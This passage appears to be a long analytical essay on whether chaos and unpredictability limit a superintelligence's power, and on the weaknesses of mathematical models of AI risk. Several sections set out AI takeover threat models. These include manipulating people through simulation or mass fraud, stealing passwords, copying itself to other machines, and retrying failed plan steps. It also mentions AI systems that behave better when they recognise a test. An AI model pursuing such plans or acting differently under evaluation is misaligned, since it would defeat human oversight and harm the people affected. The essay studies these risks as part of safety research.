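AI Impacts compares three games. Tic-tac-toe is so easy that people already play it perfectly. Chess is hard, but computers have beaten the best human players since 1997, so people were far from playing it perfectly. Predicting the path of a pinball is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. If many of the skills that matter in a conflict between people and AI are like predicting a pinball, a superintelligence would have a smaller advantage than its intelligence suggests.

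### Predicting a particular person

The human brain is the most important case. An AI trying to manipulate someone might simulate that person's brain, test thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence that such a simulation would soon diverge from the real brain. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at retinas. At low frequencies, the retinas responded the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeated only every second flash, and above 12, only every fourth. Above 15, it was chaotic. The logistic map also becomes chaotic through this kind of period doubling.

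Evidence for chaos in the whole brain is less clear. During epileptic seizures, the brain's electrical activity is chaotic, and small differences double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity show chaos or noise.

AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would stop matching it within a second. That estimate may be too short, because the time an error takes to double differs from the prediction horizon. At the rate of error growth measured in seizures, an error of one millionth would take 6 to 10 seconds to reach full size. But the difference hardly matters for an AI predicting what someone will do next month.

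A more serious problem is that two brains can differ in detail and still produce the same decision. People leave a burning house whatever their individual neurons are doing, and con artists can deceive people without simulating their neurons. AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable and that statistical forecasts may work where exact ones fail. Statistical forecasts would be enough for many harmful purposes. If an AI sends a fraudulent message to a million people, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling for it, the AI can expect between 900 and 1,100 victims without knowing who they will be.

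The argument is stronger against plans that rely on a long chain of particular events. In one story that Heninger and Johnson had heard but never found in writing, an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off events that end with tiny factories capable of killing everyone. The chain would pass through a chaotic system somewhere, so the AI could not have calculated what came next. Heninger and Johnson add that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

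### Does intelligence matter less for long-term goals?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a related argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they expect extra intelligence to help less with plans that take years and involve many people, because beyond some point even a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. They imagine a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They think the all-AI company would have little or no advantage, so people with ordinary AI tools could compete successfully against an AI with long-term goals.

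Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from Swedish men's scores on an army entrance test. Doctors averaged 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8, while members of parliament averaged 6.4 and mayors 6.2. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer horizons.

AI Impacts offers another explanation: leaders also need qualities such as charisma, and the people who have them don't always have the highest scores. It also objects that finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world is difficult. Chaos may reduce the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but this does not show that people are already close to the best possible performance. Heninger and Johnson therefore doubt that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, though they agree that chaos matters.

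The same table presents a further difficulty, because chief executives' average scores rise with company size, from 5.8 at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 at those with 25 to 249 and 6.7 at those with 250 or more. Barak and Edelman count the number of people involved as part of a decision's horizon, so among chief executives a longer horizon goes with higher scores. The table also compares only people, so it cannot show how well an AI would plan if it thought much faster than anyone and ran thousands of copies of itself.

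### Control without long forecasts

The writer Gwern Branwen and other critics replied to AI Impacts that predicting a system and controlling it are different tasks. Expert pinball players catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it to them. This keeps the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table, so they don't need to work out a dozen bounces in advance. Branwen says the best players can keep going for days, until they are too tired to continue.

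Feedback makes control possible even among the bumpers. Suppose a machine could touch the ball after every bounce and correct its path to within 0.1 mm. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the machine would correct it again, so the ball could stay among the bumpers indefinitely. The machine would have to be fast, but it would only need to predict one bounce ahead, and its measurements could be a million times less precise than those of the forecaster who could predict 12 bounces. Branwen gives the example of fusion reactors, where fast and fairly simple controllers hold an unstable plasma in place.

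In the early 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann expected that people would predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones (Dubé and Després, 2000, *The Control of Dynamical Systems*). In 1985 the physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake, because a small push to a chaotic system would only produce a different chaotic motion. But *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to control chaos with small pushes, as von Neumann had hoped.

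Their method relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many regular cycles. It never settles into any of them because they are unstable. The controller proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses one of the unstable cycles as its target.
2. It waits until the system happens to pass close to that cycle, as a chaotic path eventually does.
3. It changes a parameter slightly, so that the next step lands almost exactly on the cycle.
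4. It measures the remaining deviation and repeats the correction at every step.

The logistic map at r = 4 shows how small the corrections can be. Its simplest unstable cycle is the fixed point at 0.75, where the slope is −2. Each step therefore doubles a small deviation u and reverses its sign. Raising r by δr adds about 0.75 × 0.25 × δr, or 0.1875·δr, to the next value. The two effects cancel if

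−2u + 0.1875·δr = 0, so δr ≈ 10.7u

If the controller may change r by at most 0.04, or 1 per cent, it can act when x is within 0.00375 of the target. Suppose x = 0.753. Without control, the next values are 0.744, 0.762 and 0.726, and the population soon returns to chaos. If the controller raises r to 4.032 for one step, the next value is 0.7499. A second correction to r, of less than 0.001, brings x to within a ten-millionth of 0.75.

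Smaller corrections require a longer wait for the population to come near the target. Without control, the population comes within 0.00375 of the target about once every 180 steps on average. If the permitted change in r were ten times smaller, the wait would be ten times longer. *Existence of Unpredictable Solutions and Chaos* (2016) describes the same trade-off for a similar equation.

The sensitivity to small differences that ruins long forecasts also makes it possible to control a chaotic system with small adjustments. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that when a system has a stable cycle, small changes to a parameter can only alter that cycle slightly, whereas in a chaotic system they can select one of many very different cycles. The controller does not need to know the system's equations, because it can estimate the slopes from past observations. By the end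 of 1990, experimenters had used the method to switch a physical system between two cycles at will.

But the controller must observe the system, have something it can adjust, and correct errors before they grow too large. If it stops making corrections, a deviation of one ten-millionth grows to 0.1 in about 20 steps. AI Impacts lists similar conditions for controlling a person. If chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of atoms, a controller would have to make precise corrections inside the brain more than once a second.

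Chaos is a good reason to doubt that an AI could completely control someone's brain. But a manipulator may only need a password or a signature, and it gets new information with every reply in a conversation.

### How much predictable structure is left?

Another objection is that the argument from chaos would also rule out ambitious plans that people have already carried out, such as travelling to the Moon and surviving in Antarctica. The argument's premises are that chaos is common, that good plans require predictions, and that no intelligence can predict chaotic systems for long, and these apply to people as well as to AI. People succeeded by finding the parts of the world that are predictable, such as the path of a spacecraft, and by building things that work under many conditions, such as a roof that keeps out rain whether or not anyone forecast it.

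The argument places the ceiling near human ability only if we also assume that people have already discovered most of the useful regularities in the world. Nobody has shown this, and anyone who expects science to keep progressing has a reason to doubt it. An AI might also outdo people without finding new regularities, by making the same predictions faster, more cheaply and without getting tired.

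Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts concede that it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and that people can sometimes choose which chaotic pattern occurs. They conclude that there are fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones. The remaining disagreement, which pure mathematics cannot settle, is about how many important tasks depend on the truly unpredictable systems.

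### The weather as a test

The weather is a good test because it is chaotic and forecasters can check their predictions every day. AI Impacts states that it can't be predicted more than ten days ahead, except statistically. The traditional limit is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that limit to a 1966 report on an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days.

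Lorenz later gave a theoretical reason for such a limit. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so each step to more detailed measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive steps added 7 days, then 3.5, then 1.75 and so on, the total could never exceed 14 days. For the logistic map, the forecast horizon keeps growing without limit as measurements improve.

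Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed. The average error after ten days fell by 86 per cent. In 61 cases, they fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather. By a common standard, these forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

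This method cannot forecast next month's weather, because it requires already knowing that weather. In GraphCast, small errors double about once a day from the third day onwards, so by day 30 they would be more than a hundred million times larger. No network of weather stations and satellites is accurate enough to keep such errors small for that long. The adjustments also partly corrected for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim used the adjusted starting conditions in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

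Vonich and Hakim now say that a later experiment casts doubt on their 30-day result as evidence of a longer natural limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the original starting conditions and adjusted GraphCast itself. Its error over ten days fell by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they achieved by adjusting the starting conditions. A close fit therefore does not show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. The fit may also be partly overfitting, in which the adjustments match one stretch of weather without correcting any real error.

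GraphCast may also be more predictable than the real atmosphere. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models generally lack the very fast growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this explanation on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In a network trained only on widely spaced readings of the slow variables, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself. That network also forecast the slow variables about seven times better than one trained on all the data.

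Their result weakens the case for a 30-day limit, but it also shows that a forecaster can do better by ignoring details that nobody can predict for long. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) applied this idea with an AI system that forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The system performed about as well as the best physics-based forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. It cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon in week six, but it may help a farmer decide what to plant. Detailed forecasts still have a limit, but some patterns are predictable beyond it, and people had not found all of them.

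### Which takeover plans need exact prediction?

Chaos rules out plans in which an AI acts once and then relies on an exact sequence of distant events. The AI could not say one carefully chosen sentence and be confident that it would cause a particular political crisis ten years later. It also could not use a simulation of a particular official to reliably predict what that person would decide on a given day next year, if the decision depended on chaotic details.

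Most takeover scenarios do not depend on such predictions. Engineers design computers to do the same thing every time, so an AI could steal passwords or copy itself to other machines without forecasting anything chaotic. It could also gain influence gradually as companies and governments gave it more work, or help someone build a weapon whose effects are not sensitive to small details. Chaos does not prevent any of these scenarios, though that does not make them likely.

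An AI could carry out a long plan even in an unpredictable world if it could correct its mistakes. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. If a single failure ruins the plan, it succeeds only 12 per cent of the time. If the AI can notice a failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan succeeds 82 per cent of the time. But the AI would typically fail about twice along the way, and each failure would give people a chance to discover the plan.

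Restricting what an AI can observe and do would make chaos a much greater obstacle, because the AI could no longer adjust its actions as events unfolded. The restrictions would come too late if the AI had already started something that could continue without it, such as a copy of itself on another computer.

People can also make themselves harder to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent, however intelligent, can expect to win more than a third of the rounds by predicting someone who chooses each move by rolling a die. But Branwen mentions a robot, built by the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan, that wins without predicting. It watches the player's hand with a high-speed camera and forms the winning shape before the person can see the delay. Rolling a die would not help against this robot, but the person could counter it if both moves were hidden until neither player could change them.

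## What are the objections to such models, and how strong are they?

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast *EconTalk* that people who fear an AI catastrophe had never produced a mathematical model of it. He said there are many models of COVID-19 and climate change, which anyone can inspect and test against data. He had asked well-informed people about models of existential risk from AI, the risk that it kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future, and concluded that "there isn't a single model done". The programme's summary, which Cowen reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), adds that he thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of an uncertain risk.

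In the online discussion *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, one contributor had built a small simulation in which alignment first rises, then falls rapidly once AI systems are better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. Cowen reportedly agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. Another contributor pointed to a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies the estimated probabilities of six steps towards catastrophe to get about 5 per cent. Carlsmith's assumptions are easy to inspect, but the probabilities are personal judgements, and nothing in the calculation changes over time. A third contributor thought that any mathematics at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows what the technology or its goals will be.

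One reply in the same discussion imagines someone claiming, ten million years ago, that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a ground sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. To foresee the threat, an analyst would have needed a story about the invention of weapons rather than a model.

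This shows that a danger can be real even when nobody can model it, so the lack of a model is not evidence of safety. But the same analyst could have imagined many other stories, almost none of which would have come true. The reply therefore doesn't support claims to know how large the danger is or when it will come.

Cowen's complaint was slightly overstated even in 2023, because Han and colleagues had published their model of a race between AI developers in 2019. Researchers have since published more mathematical models of AI races, self-improvement and the political response to AI. His demand that such models be tested against data is much harder to meet.

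### What number is "alignment"?

Several of these models contain quantities with no unit. A value of 0.6 for public grievance or social resilience means nothing until someone explains how to measure it.

Scientists can sometimes measure a quantity usefully before they can define it. People used thermometers for more than two centuries before physicists had a good theory of heat, and temperature became a useful quantity because different thermometers agreed. Tests of alignment do not yet agree. In work by Kutasov and colleagues, some training raised Claude models' scores on one test but not on separate audits. Narrower quantities, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, are safer to use for now.

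Good measurements may still not reveal which equation is right. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability: the data do not pin down the equation or its parameters. Suppose that researchers agree on an index of social resilience, R, and watch it fall from 0.90 to 0.72 in four years. The fall would fit either of the two repair rules compared earlier for a society's institutions:

dR/dt = r(1 − R) − h

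dR/dt = rR(1 − R) − h

Again, h is the steady damage from AI, and r sets the speed of repair. The table uses r = 0.2355 and h = 0.0941 for the upper equation, in which weak institutions rebuild fast, and r = 0.4 and h = 0.11 for the lower equation, in which they rebuild slowly.

| Year | Weak institutions rebuild fast | Weak institutions rebuild slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
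| 2 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| 3 | 0.748 | 0.749 |
| 4 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 39 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

One society levels off at 0.60 and the other collapses, but their curves differ by about 0.001 during the four years on record. If the survey has an error of 0.02, nobody could tell them apart for eight years.

Even when a model's equation is correct, early growth may not show how far something will eventually spread. A computer virus at first spreads at the rate βc − δ, the infection rate minus the removal rate. Growth of 5 per cent a day fits an infection rate of 0.10 and a removal rate of 0.05, which would eventually leave half of all machines infected. It also fits rates of 0.55 and 0.50, which would leave only 9 per cent infected.

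The best answer is to collect evidence that separates the candidates, rather than more of the same kind. Timing how long owners take to remove the virus gives δ directly. For social resilience, researchers could study a region where institutions are already weak. At R = 0.3, repair adds 0.165 a year under the upper equation and only 0.084 under the lower, which makes the two equations much easier to tell apart.

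*Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (Dethier, 2021) describes a case from astronomy in which two nearly identical orbits imply completely different laws of gravity. If a planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at a focus, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but if the Sun is at the centre, gravity grows in proportion to the distance. The planets' orbits are so close to circular that seventeenth-century astronomers could barely have told the two apart. Newton relied instead on the direction in which each planet's ellipse points, which stays almost fixed and would not do so if the force departed much from the inverse-square law.

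Identifiability is a serious problem for models of whole societies, because the historical record is short and nobody can run the experiments needed to choose between equations. It is less serious for language models, because researchers can disturb these systems as often as they like and measure the response.

### Nearly right equations

A forecaster who cannot find the exact equation may hope that a close one will do. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, attack this hope with a thought experiment about fish in a pond. A demon knows the true equation and the exact number of fish. The demon's Senior Apprentice knows the equation but can measure the population only approximately. The Freshman has the same measurements but uses the wrong equation, the logistic map at r = 4. Each week the true population is lower than the Freshman's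 rule implies by

0.08·x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)²

where x is the present population on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is never more than 0.005.

Both apprentices take 1,024 starting values that fit the measurement, apply their own rule to each, and turn the results into probabilities. Their forecasts are similar for two and four weeks ahead, but at eight weeks they hardly overlap, and the Freshman's forecast gives a very low probability to what actually happens. Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation from 2,048 different starting points, and the eight-week forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of cases.

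Even the four-week forecasts are dangerous to rely on. In the story, the Freshman opens a casino and uses them to set the odds. Nine gamblers with no extra knowledge bet by simple rules, and after 2,500 rounds seven of them have at least ten times their original money. When Frigg and colleagues simulated 2,048 such casinos with £1 million each, most went bankrupt after a few rounds and none lasted beyond about 40.

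Frigg and colleagues call this sensitivity to small errors in a model's equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to initial conditions. They think it is worse than chaos because a forecaster can allow for measurement errors by giving probabilities, but has no equally good remedy for a wrong equation. They therefore want anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model to show that small errors in its equations do little harm. They admit that they have plausible arguments but no rigorous proof that the problem is general.

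*The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin, 2016) replies that most of these claims are overstated. This paper and a companion article, *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the case as an argument by analogy from errors in starting values to errors in equations, and look for places where the analogy fails. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) works out the mathematics. There is a natural way to measure the distance between two populations of fish, but not between two equations. Two equations can give nearly the same result for one step and still describe very different processes.

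Nabergall and colleagues also reject generalising from the pond example to nonlinear models. Frigg and colleagues base this generalisation on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if all equations sufficiently similar to its own produce the same overall pattern of behaviour. It lacks this property if, however similar we require the equations to be, at least one behaves differently. Knowing that a system lacks structural stability therefore doesn't establish how many similar equations behave differently, how far their forecasts go wrong or how soon. The Solar System lacks structural stability, according to Nabergall and colleagues, yet astronomers predict its motion extremely well.

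Nabergall and colleagues accept that errors in a model's equations can ruin a forecast. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached land in 2012, a European weather model correctly sent it towards New York, while an American one sent it out to sea. But they think modellers have to judge such cases one by one. Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail and that structural instability does limit probability forecasts in principle.

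In the pond example, the logistic map is chaotic at r = 4 and doubles small differences at each step on average, so an error of 0.005 in the first week grows to about 0.64 by the eighth and ruins the forecast. At r = 2.8, where the population settles at a stable 0.643, adding 0.005 to every new value hardly matters because it moves the resting point by less than 0.003. Forecasts can also go wrong without chaos. The two equations for social resilience are not chaotic, but they lead to different outcomes because only one has a stable state above zero.

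The Freshman's probabilities are also too narrow, because they allow for errors in counting fish but not in the equation. Running several plausible equations would give a wider range that better reflects the uncertainty, but only if at least one of them is close to the truth.

Dethier considers the comparison with chaos a distraction, because how serious an error is depends on the purpose of the forecast. Newton's theory is wrong about Mercury's orbit, but the error over a century is about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width. Dethier proposes asking whether a conclusion is "safe", meaning that it would have nearly as much support under other, equally plausible assumptions. The prediction that institutions collapse in year 39 is not safe, since another equation fits the same record without predicting a collapse. The claim that a long delay can destabilise a strong correction is safer,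 because it holds in models of room temperature, insect populations and regulation. Structural error is therefore a very strong objection to a date or probability from a single equation, but a weak one to a result that many different equations share.

### People who read the forecast

Unlike fish, people can read forecasts about themselves and may act to prevent what a forecaster predicts. The philosopher Karl Popper raised a related problem for planned societies. According to Weinert's *Laplace's Demon* (2016), Popper argued that unexpected events force planners to make new plans, which interfere with the earlier ones and destroy their predictive value. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that an equation fitted under one government policy may fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

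The COVID-19 models that Cowen mentioned had this difficulty. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to slow the epidemic. A week later the government announced a lockdown, and far fewer people died in that wave. Because the estimate assumed that nobody would react, the lower death toll neither refutes nor confirms it.

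A forecast can sometimes take its own effect into account. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed how. Let f be the published probability of a disaster and g(f) the probability after people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if

g(f) = f

Suppose that the risk would be 36 per cent if the forecaster published a zero, and that every 10 points in the published figure lead people to reduce the risk by 2 points. Then g(f) = 0.36 − 0.2f, and the forecaster should publish 30 per cent, where g(f) = f. Such a point always exists if g has no jumps. Because the risk must lie between 0 and 1, g(f) is at least as large as f when f = 0 and no larger than f when f = 1, so the two must be equal at some f from 0 to 1.

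Real reactions to a forecast often jump at a threshold. Suppose that a government acts only if the published risk is at least 20 per cent, and that its action reduces the risk from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. Publishing any figure of 20 per cent or more makes the true risk 5 per cent, and publishing any lower figure leaves it at 30 per cent, so no single figure is correct. The forecaster can instead publish two figures, 30 per cent if the government does not act and 5 per cent if it does. Many dynamical models are best used like this, with the policy as a parameter that the reader can change.

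Adding people's responses to a model works if the modeller knows which responses are possible, has measured how people choose between them, and has reason to expect the pattern to last. A plausible guess about how people choose is not enough. For example, developers in the race model of Han and colleagues copy more successful rivals, but such copying explained little of what people did in a similar game.

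Some responses by AI systems are easy to include in a dynamical model. If an AI system behaves better when it recognises a test, researchers can vary how realistic the test looks and measure the effect. An AI system that searches for actions its overseers have not thought of is much harder to include, because nobody can measure a response that has not been invented. Popper similarly argued that the course of history cannot be predicted, because it depends on future discoveries, which nobody can know in advance.

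One partial answer is to prove a limit that holds whatever the other side does. Choosing moves by die roll in rock-paper-scissors sets such a limit, and so does an engineer's stability proof. But such a proof covers only the moves it lists. The objection still applies to forecasts of what highly capable AI systems and governments will do to each other over decades, because nobody has a list of their possible moves.

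### Borrowed words

The terms of dynamical systems theory are easier to borrow than its mathematics, and catastrophe theory is the best-known cautionary example. In the 1960s the French mathematician René Thom studied systems that always move towards the lowest nearby point of a smooth landscape. Slow changes in a few parameters can reshape the landscape until the low point a system occupies disappears and the system jumps to another. Thom found that with no more than four parameters, such jumps typically take one of seven basic forms.

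The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman gave the theory its name and applied it widely in the 1970s, for example to aggressive dogs, stock-market crashes and prison riots. Zeeman's favourite form was the cusp:

dx/dt = b + ax − x³

When a = 3 and b rises slowly from a low value, the state x stays on a lower branch until b reaches 2, then jumps from −1 to 2. It returns to the lower branch only when b has fallen to −2. For a dog, x might range from flight to attack, with a and b depending on its fear and rage. A frightened dog that becomes steadily angrier would then attack suddenly.

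Thom's classification gives the shape of such a jump, but it has no units and applies only to systems that follow a suitable landscape, and nobody had shown that dogs or prisons do. Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the applications in *Nature* in 1977, and *Science* published an article titled "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes" the same year. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), Sussmann and Zahler took a model of war by Zeeman and C. A. Isnard as their main example. They argued that the catastrophes in such models are supposed to explain behaviour but only restate that sudden changes occur.

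Catastrophe theory's reputation fell sharply, although its mathematics was sound. It survives as part of the study of bifurcations, and it works well where physics supplies the landscape, as in the stability of ships or the bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool. Its standing in the social sciences is less clear. Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, blames much of the backlash on overly simple applications that were not designed for statistical testing. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* gives economists a step-by-step procedure for using the theory, and concludes that following it shows that the theory has limited relevance to economics.

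Zeeman's defenders reasonably reply that a cusp model implies more than a sudden jump. If a prison riot follows a cusp, restoring the conditions of the day before will not end it, and the prison will rarely stay halfway between calm and riot. Observers could find either prediction false. A verbal comparison becomes a scientific model when someone states such predictions and checks them.

The same standard separates good from bad uses of the vocabulary in AI research. Jones, for example, checked the Lyapunov exponents of language-model loops against the times at which runs separated. By contrast, calling a common outcome an attractor without disturbing the system only renames the outcome. Perrier's model of catastrophic losses uses catastrophe theory itself, but its main parameter still has no agreed meaning. This objection is fatal to some papers, but it does not count against the mathematics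 or researchers who make the measurements.

### Simulations that return their assumptions

In 1971 Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, published *World Dynamics*. The book simulated the world's population, capital, food, natural resources and pollution. In its basic run, the population peaks in the twenty-first century and then declines as resources run down.

In 1973, the economist William Nordhaus criticized Jay Forrester's world model in a paper called "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He found that none of the relationships between the model's 43 variables came from actual data. In one of them, births increased with living standards if nothing else changed, whereas birth rates had fallen in countries that became rich. The model also had no technical progress, and no prices to make people use less of a resource as it became scarce. When Nordhaus changed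 the assumptions about population, technology or the replacement of scarce resources, the results changed dramatically.

A calculation with a single resource shows why technology matters so much. Suppose that the supply would last 250 years at the present rate of use, but use grows by a fraction u each year. The supply runs out after T years, where

T = ln(1 + 250u)/u

If use grows by 3 per cent a year, the supply lasts 71 years. If recycling and better technology reduce the growth to 1 per cent, it lasts 125 years. If they make use fall by 1 per cent a year, all future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at the present rate, so the supply never runs out. Leaving technical progress out of a model therefore determines much of the result, however many other equations the model contains.

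Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken single relationships out of context. In the complete model, births also depended on crowding, food and pollution, so population growth could slow as the world became richer. Their reply was a fair answer on births, but it did not include the missing data.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a more detailed successor to Forrester's model. In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner compared it with 30 years of data and found that the world had followed its standard scenario, which ends in collapse, fairly closely. Gaya Herrington made a new comparison in 2021 with four scenarios. The two that fitted best were one that ends in collapse and one in which very rapid technical progress leads to a milder decline. The scenarios had only just begun to separate by about 2020, so, as with the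 two equations for social resilience, the good fit could not show which one the world was following.

Defenders of simulation can answer that the conclusion of any deduction is already contained in its assumptions, and nobody dismisses a mathematical proof for that reason. People are bad at working out in their heads how several feedback loops and delays will interact, and a simulation can show them an unexpected consequence of their own beliefs.

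This is a good defence of simulation as a check on reasoning, but it does not make the output a forecast. The modeller also has to vary the assumptions and report which of them control the result. WillPetillo and colleagues had not yet done this for their model of an AI pause. Critics, rather than the original modellers, did it for *AI 2027* and found that the shape of one curve largely determined the predicted date. The objection that a simulation only returns its assumptions is correct when nobody has done this check.

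### What simple models are good for

A model that cannot predict anything may still help expose a bad argument. People sometimes argue that an AI able to improve itself must quickly become vastly more capable. A contributor to the discussion of Cowen's challenge offered the counterexample of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. It can process its own code repeatedly with more aggressive settings. Each version should be slightly better than the last and slightly better at finding improvements, but nobody expects the compiler to quickly become vastly more capable. The argument therefore needs a further premise about how quickly the gains shrink.

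The same contributor offered $300 for a model that supplied this premise. The model should show which growth curves lead to an enormous increase in capability on fixed hardware, and how the answer changes if the AI can rent more computers or invest in better chip factories. The modeller should then compare these curves with measured trends in AI. Finally, the model must not imply that a self-improving AI should have destroyed humanity in 1982. Such tests against the past take little effort, and any model of an intelligence explosion should have to pass them.

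Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a broader case for complex-systems thinking in 2022. They regard neural networks, AI companies and the research community as complex systems, and draw practical lessons from the study of other such systems:

- An enlarged system does not behave like the small one, so a safe small model does not guarantee a safe large one.
- Inspecting a system's structure rarely reveals how it will fail, so testing and experience are essential.
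- Accidents usually have many contributing causes, so a company's incentives, safety budget and culture matter as well as its technical methods.
- Nobody knows which research will succeed, so the field should support many approaches at once.

These lessons come from experience in many industries and from older writing on systems, not from equations. One reader of their essay objected that nonlinear mathematics would be very hard to apply to a community of researchers, and the closest precedent the reader could think of was the epidemic models used for COVID-19. The reader also disputed the claim that breaking a complex system into parts distorts it, because epidemic models do this and still capture the feedback. The reader thought the essay's lists of separate factors were an example of the linear thinking it warned against. Another reader asked how lessons from repeated accidents could help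 if the first serious accident with AI were also the last.

Both criticisms have some merit, but at least one of the lessons can be expressed in equations. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that safety factors multiply, so neglecting one can undo the work on all the others. Suppose a company divides ten units of effort between technical research, x, and safety culture, y. If safety is x + y, every split gives 10. If safety is x·y, an even split gives 25, a nine-to-one split gives 9, and putting all ten units into one factor gives 0.

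A third possibility is that research and culture are independent barriers, that an accident happens only if both fail, and that each unit of effort spent on a barrier halves its chance of failing. The chance of an accident is then (½)^x·(½)^y, or about 0.1 per cent however the effort is split. Spreading the effort is essential in the first case and makes no difference in the other two. Whether the advice is right for a particular company therefore depends on whether a strong safety culture can make up for weak technical research. Past accidents in other industries could help its managers judge this.
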